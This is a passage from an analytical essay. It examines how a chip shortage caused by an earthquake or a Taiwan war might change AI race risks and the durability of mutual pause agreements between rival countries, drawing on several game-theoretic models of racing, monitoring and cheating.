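| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages are useful only for comparing rows and columns, because nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real AI companies. More enmity and more teams both increase the risk in the table, although with a larger *μ*, adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to cut corners.

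That last result depends on the highest score always winning. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by states that learn they are close. Uncertainty about a rival can also drive a race by itself. The United States did not know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

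### What the two cutoffs change

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include time. Delaying both the prize and the disaster by a year would not change any team's choice, so in the model a chip cutoff matters only if it changes the gap between teams, the enmity between them, the number of teams or what they know.

Either cutoff would probably narrow the gap, because followers could keep copying the leader while its research slowed. If the gap is 0.3, enmity is 0.5 and all capabilities are known, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. If an earthquake narrows the gap to 0.2, the risk rises to 60%. If a war also narrows the gap to 0.2 but raises enmity to 1, the risk rises to 80%.

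But a war could reduce the number of teams. If the American government merged its companies and the combined project led its next rival by 0.5, the risk would be 50% even at full enmity. The table shows a similar trade-off. Two bitter enemies are about as dangerous as five moderately hostile teams when every team knows all the capabilities.

Other models cast doubt on whether a wide lead is safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. An earthquake that cut off the chip supply would help the laggard catch up, which could make it more willing to use the technology.

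States' fear of AI itself could matter as much as their fear of a rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe can harm a state more than a safe win would benefit it. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe much worse than losing. If they do, pausing can be in each state's own interest, though sometimes only if each trusts the other to pause too. A chip shortage caused by an earthquake would leave that possibility open, but one caused by a war would favour racing, because war would reduce trust and increase the advantage of winning. Pausing also becomes more attractive when states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence, and a long shortage might make them less sure.

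### AI under military control

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also considers what would happen if, during a war, American or Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive. The predicted results are attacks on fabs and data centres, secret projects like the one that built the atomic bomb, and even assassinations. There would be little room for safety research and even less for coordination. Sabotage by both sides might also delay advanced AI considerably, but the post's discussion of a war is, by its own description, mostly speculation.

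The atomic bomb project partly supports the prediction. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. The scientists showed this was improbable, but some stayed worried until the first test. So a secret wartime project did study a danger to its own side, while fear of Germany weighed against delay. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which was secret but not part of a shooting war, caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

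Military control would probably not end all safety work, because an army would want AI that obeys orders and resists theft. But it would hinder work that needs delay, publication or outside review much more. An enemy could hardly inspect the data centres, and a mutual pause has little chance without inspections.

The prediction also depends on leaders noticing AI. If they did not, the armed forces might take chips for other purposes, which would slow frontier AI further without starting a secret race.

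### An agreement that runs out of time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause frontier AI. The model covers the period between the arrival of an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, but because of diminishing returns, a country's research capacity doubles only once a year.

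Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the hazard, or the chance of catastrophe in any month:

hazard = (danger of the present model + danger of advancing × speed of advance) × exp(−*S*)

A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. A pause removes the danger of advancing, but the danger of the present model remains, shrinking as *S* grows.

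In Gan's calibration, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A mutual 12-month pause reduces this to 27%, and a 24-month pause to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's AI. If it cannot, the risk is still 79% with a 24-month pause.

The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by copying, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month. As the gap shrinks, there is less to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower secretly broke the agreement, the leader would have those 12 months to find out and restart.

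While both countries respect a pause, the gap between them stays the same but they accumulate chips. A follower that cheats later in the pause has more chips and catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

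On the scale in the last column, an open race is worth 1. Cooperation is worth 2.5 before monitoring costs, and a secret advance that the rival does not answer is worth 3.2. A cheater that the rival catches in time ends up in the open race. If inspectors discover cheating at a rate of *m* findings a month, and the rival has *w* months to respond, cheating does not pay as long as

*m* × *w* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)) ≈ 0.383

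A 32% chance of catching the cheater in time is therefore enough. But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so *m* cannot exceed about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on monitoring reduces each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

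Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the mechanism, and writes that there is no evidence to guide the values the countries place on survival and control. The 18-month timetable and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The result depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. Cooperation can last until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, and until month 25.5 if both countries do the same verified safety research.

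Gan's game also assumes milder risks than the model of AI development it is based on. With that model's risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible.

A further assumption is that the leader loses its strategic position if it is overtaken. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day could overtake the paused leader and still finish second. If only the order of finish mattered, this kind of cheating would not be decisive.

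### If compute stops growing

The paper does not model a halt in compute growth. Its proof that the response time shrinks to zero requires the follower's research capacity to grow. The closest case it models halves that growth, which lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. When compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

Setting growth to zero in Gan's equations, with the other inputs unchanged, gives a catch-up time of about 15 months. This time would not shrink until the fabs' restart approached, because a follower that cheated in the second year would have the same chips as one that cheated on the first day. It would then fall back towards 12 months, because a cheater could count on new chips, and after that it would shrink as it would have without the halt. On Gan's inputs, a two-year halt at the start of a long pause would therefore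 move the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to about month 43.

A slowdown helps countries cooperate only if they already have an agreement or can reach one during the shortage. It also does little for close rivals. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, or in about five if compute is fixed. Both are shorter than the 6.9 months that cooperation requires.

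In a war over Taiwan, China's own fabs might keep running. If they increased a Chinese follower's compute by half each year, its catch-up time would fall from about 14 months to between 11 and 12 over two years. That is still much slower than when compute doubles every six months and catch-up time falls to 5.7 months.

Without an agreement, the leader would keep advancing and the follower would keep copying. When both advance at steady speeds, Gan's capability gap settles at the difference between the leader's speed and the speed of the follower's own research, divided by the rate of copying. A shortage that halved both speeds but not the rate of copying would eventually halve the gap, and a narrower gap makes Armstrong and colleagues' race more dangerous. But the follower would take just as long to catch up, because its own research would also be half as fast.

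### Postponing the race or changing it

One argument that a shock would only postpone the race is that it comes without commitments or inspectors, and everyone expects the chips to return. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In that model, a shortage that held both countries back equally would leave each with the same reason as before to add capability, and to neglect safety if safety slowed it down. Companies could spend the shortage improving algorithms and reserving the first chips from the reopened fabs.

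A shortage would not create the mechanisms an agreement needs either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that political support for an agreement can depend on whether states can check that others are complying. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that it is still unclear what conditions should determine when countries relax even deliberate limits.

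The reply is that slower growth in compute gives countries more time to reach an agreement and makes the agreement easier to keep. Scott Alexander estimated that the technology for monitoring data centres under Plan A would take a year or two to get ready. Negotiators who began work on it at the start of a two-year halt might have it ready before chip supplies recovered.

Slower progress can also make restraint more profitable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety improves at a slower, fixed rate. Whenever the better AI is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In the simplest version, where the risk does not depend on how far ahead the AI is, two equal firms earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing if

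yearly risk ≥ (maximum speed − speed of safety) × profit growth per unit of capability

Suppose the yearly risk is 10%, safety advances 0.25 units a year, and profits grow by 20% for each unit both firms gain. With a maximum speed of 1 unit a year, the right-hand side is 15%, which exceeds the risk, so racing pays better. If a chip shortage halves the maximum speed, the right-hand side falls to 5% and restraint pays better. If safety progress also halves, the right-hand side is 7.5%, so restraint still pays better.

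Fudenberg and Koh's result is less decisive for a chip shortage because the maximum speed in their model is permanent, while a shortage is temporary. Firms that expect the fabs to reopen know that racing will become profitable again. Fudenberg and Koh also find a middle range of risk in which both racing and restraint are stable, so firms may keep racing because each expects the others to. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models, as they surely would under wartime secrecy.

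The reply is therefore much stronger for an earthquake than for a war, and it still depends on governments wanting an agreement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will could increase dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. By slowing that transformation, a shortage might delay both the political will and the danger. Governments that used the time would need to settle how quickly each country could add chips once the fabs reopened, because each would then again have less time to respond to cheating.
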